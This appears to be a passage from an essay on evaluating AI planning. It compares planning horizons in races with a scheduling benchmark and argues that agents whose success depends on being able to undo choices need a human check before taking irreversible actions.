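For this reason, a long horizon in races is weak evidence that a model plans well at work. Races are more useful for checking claims about what an evaluation measures. If one model scores higher on the scheduling benchmark but the other finds deeper wins in new races, there is reason to doubt that the benchmark measures planning in general. Both results could still be correct, because a model's planning horizon can differ from one kind of problem to another. The evaluator can investigate by varying depth within the scheduling problems, for instance by making a poor choice of van cause a missed delivery after two, four or six stops. A program can still find the best schedule if the problems are small enough.

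A second objection is that real work provides feedback, while a race does not let players take back a move. An agent that writes software can run the code, see an error and fix it, so a test without feedback may underestimate what it can achieve. But some actions are hard to reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a payment. Feedback comes too late for those, so the agent has to foresee the consequences. An evaluator could give the same agent two versions of the scheduling problems, only one of which lets it change earlier choices. If it succeeds only in that version, it shouldn't make irreversible choices without a human check, however long its task time horizon is.
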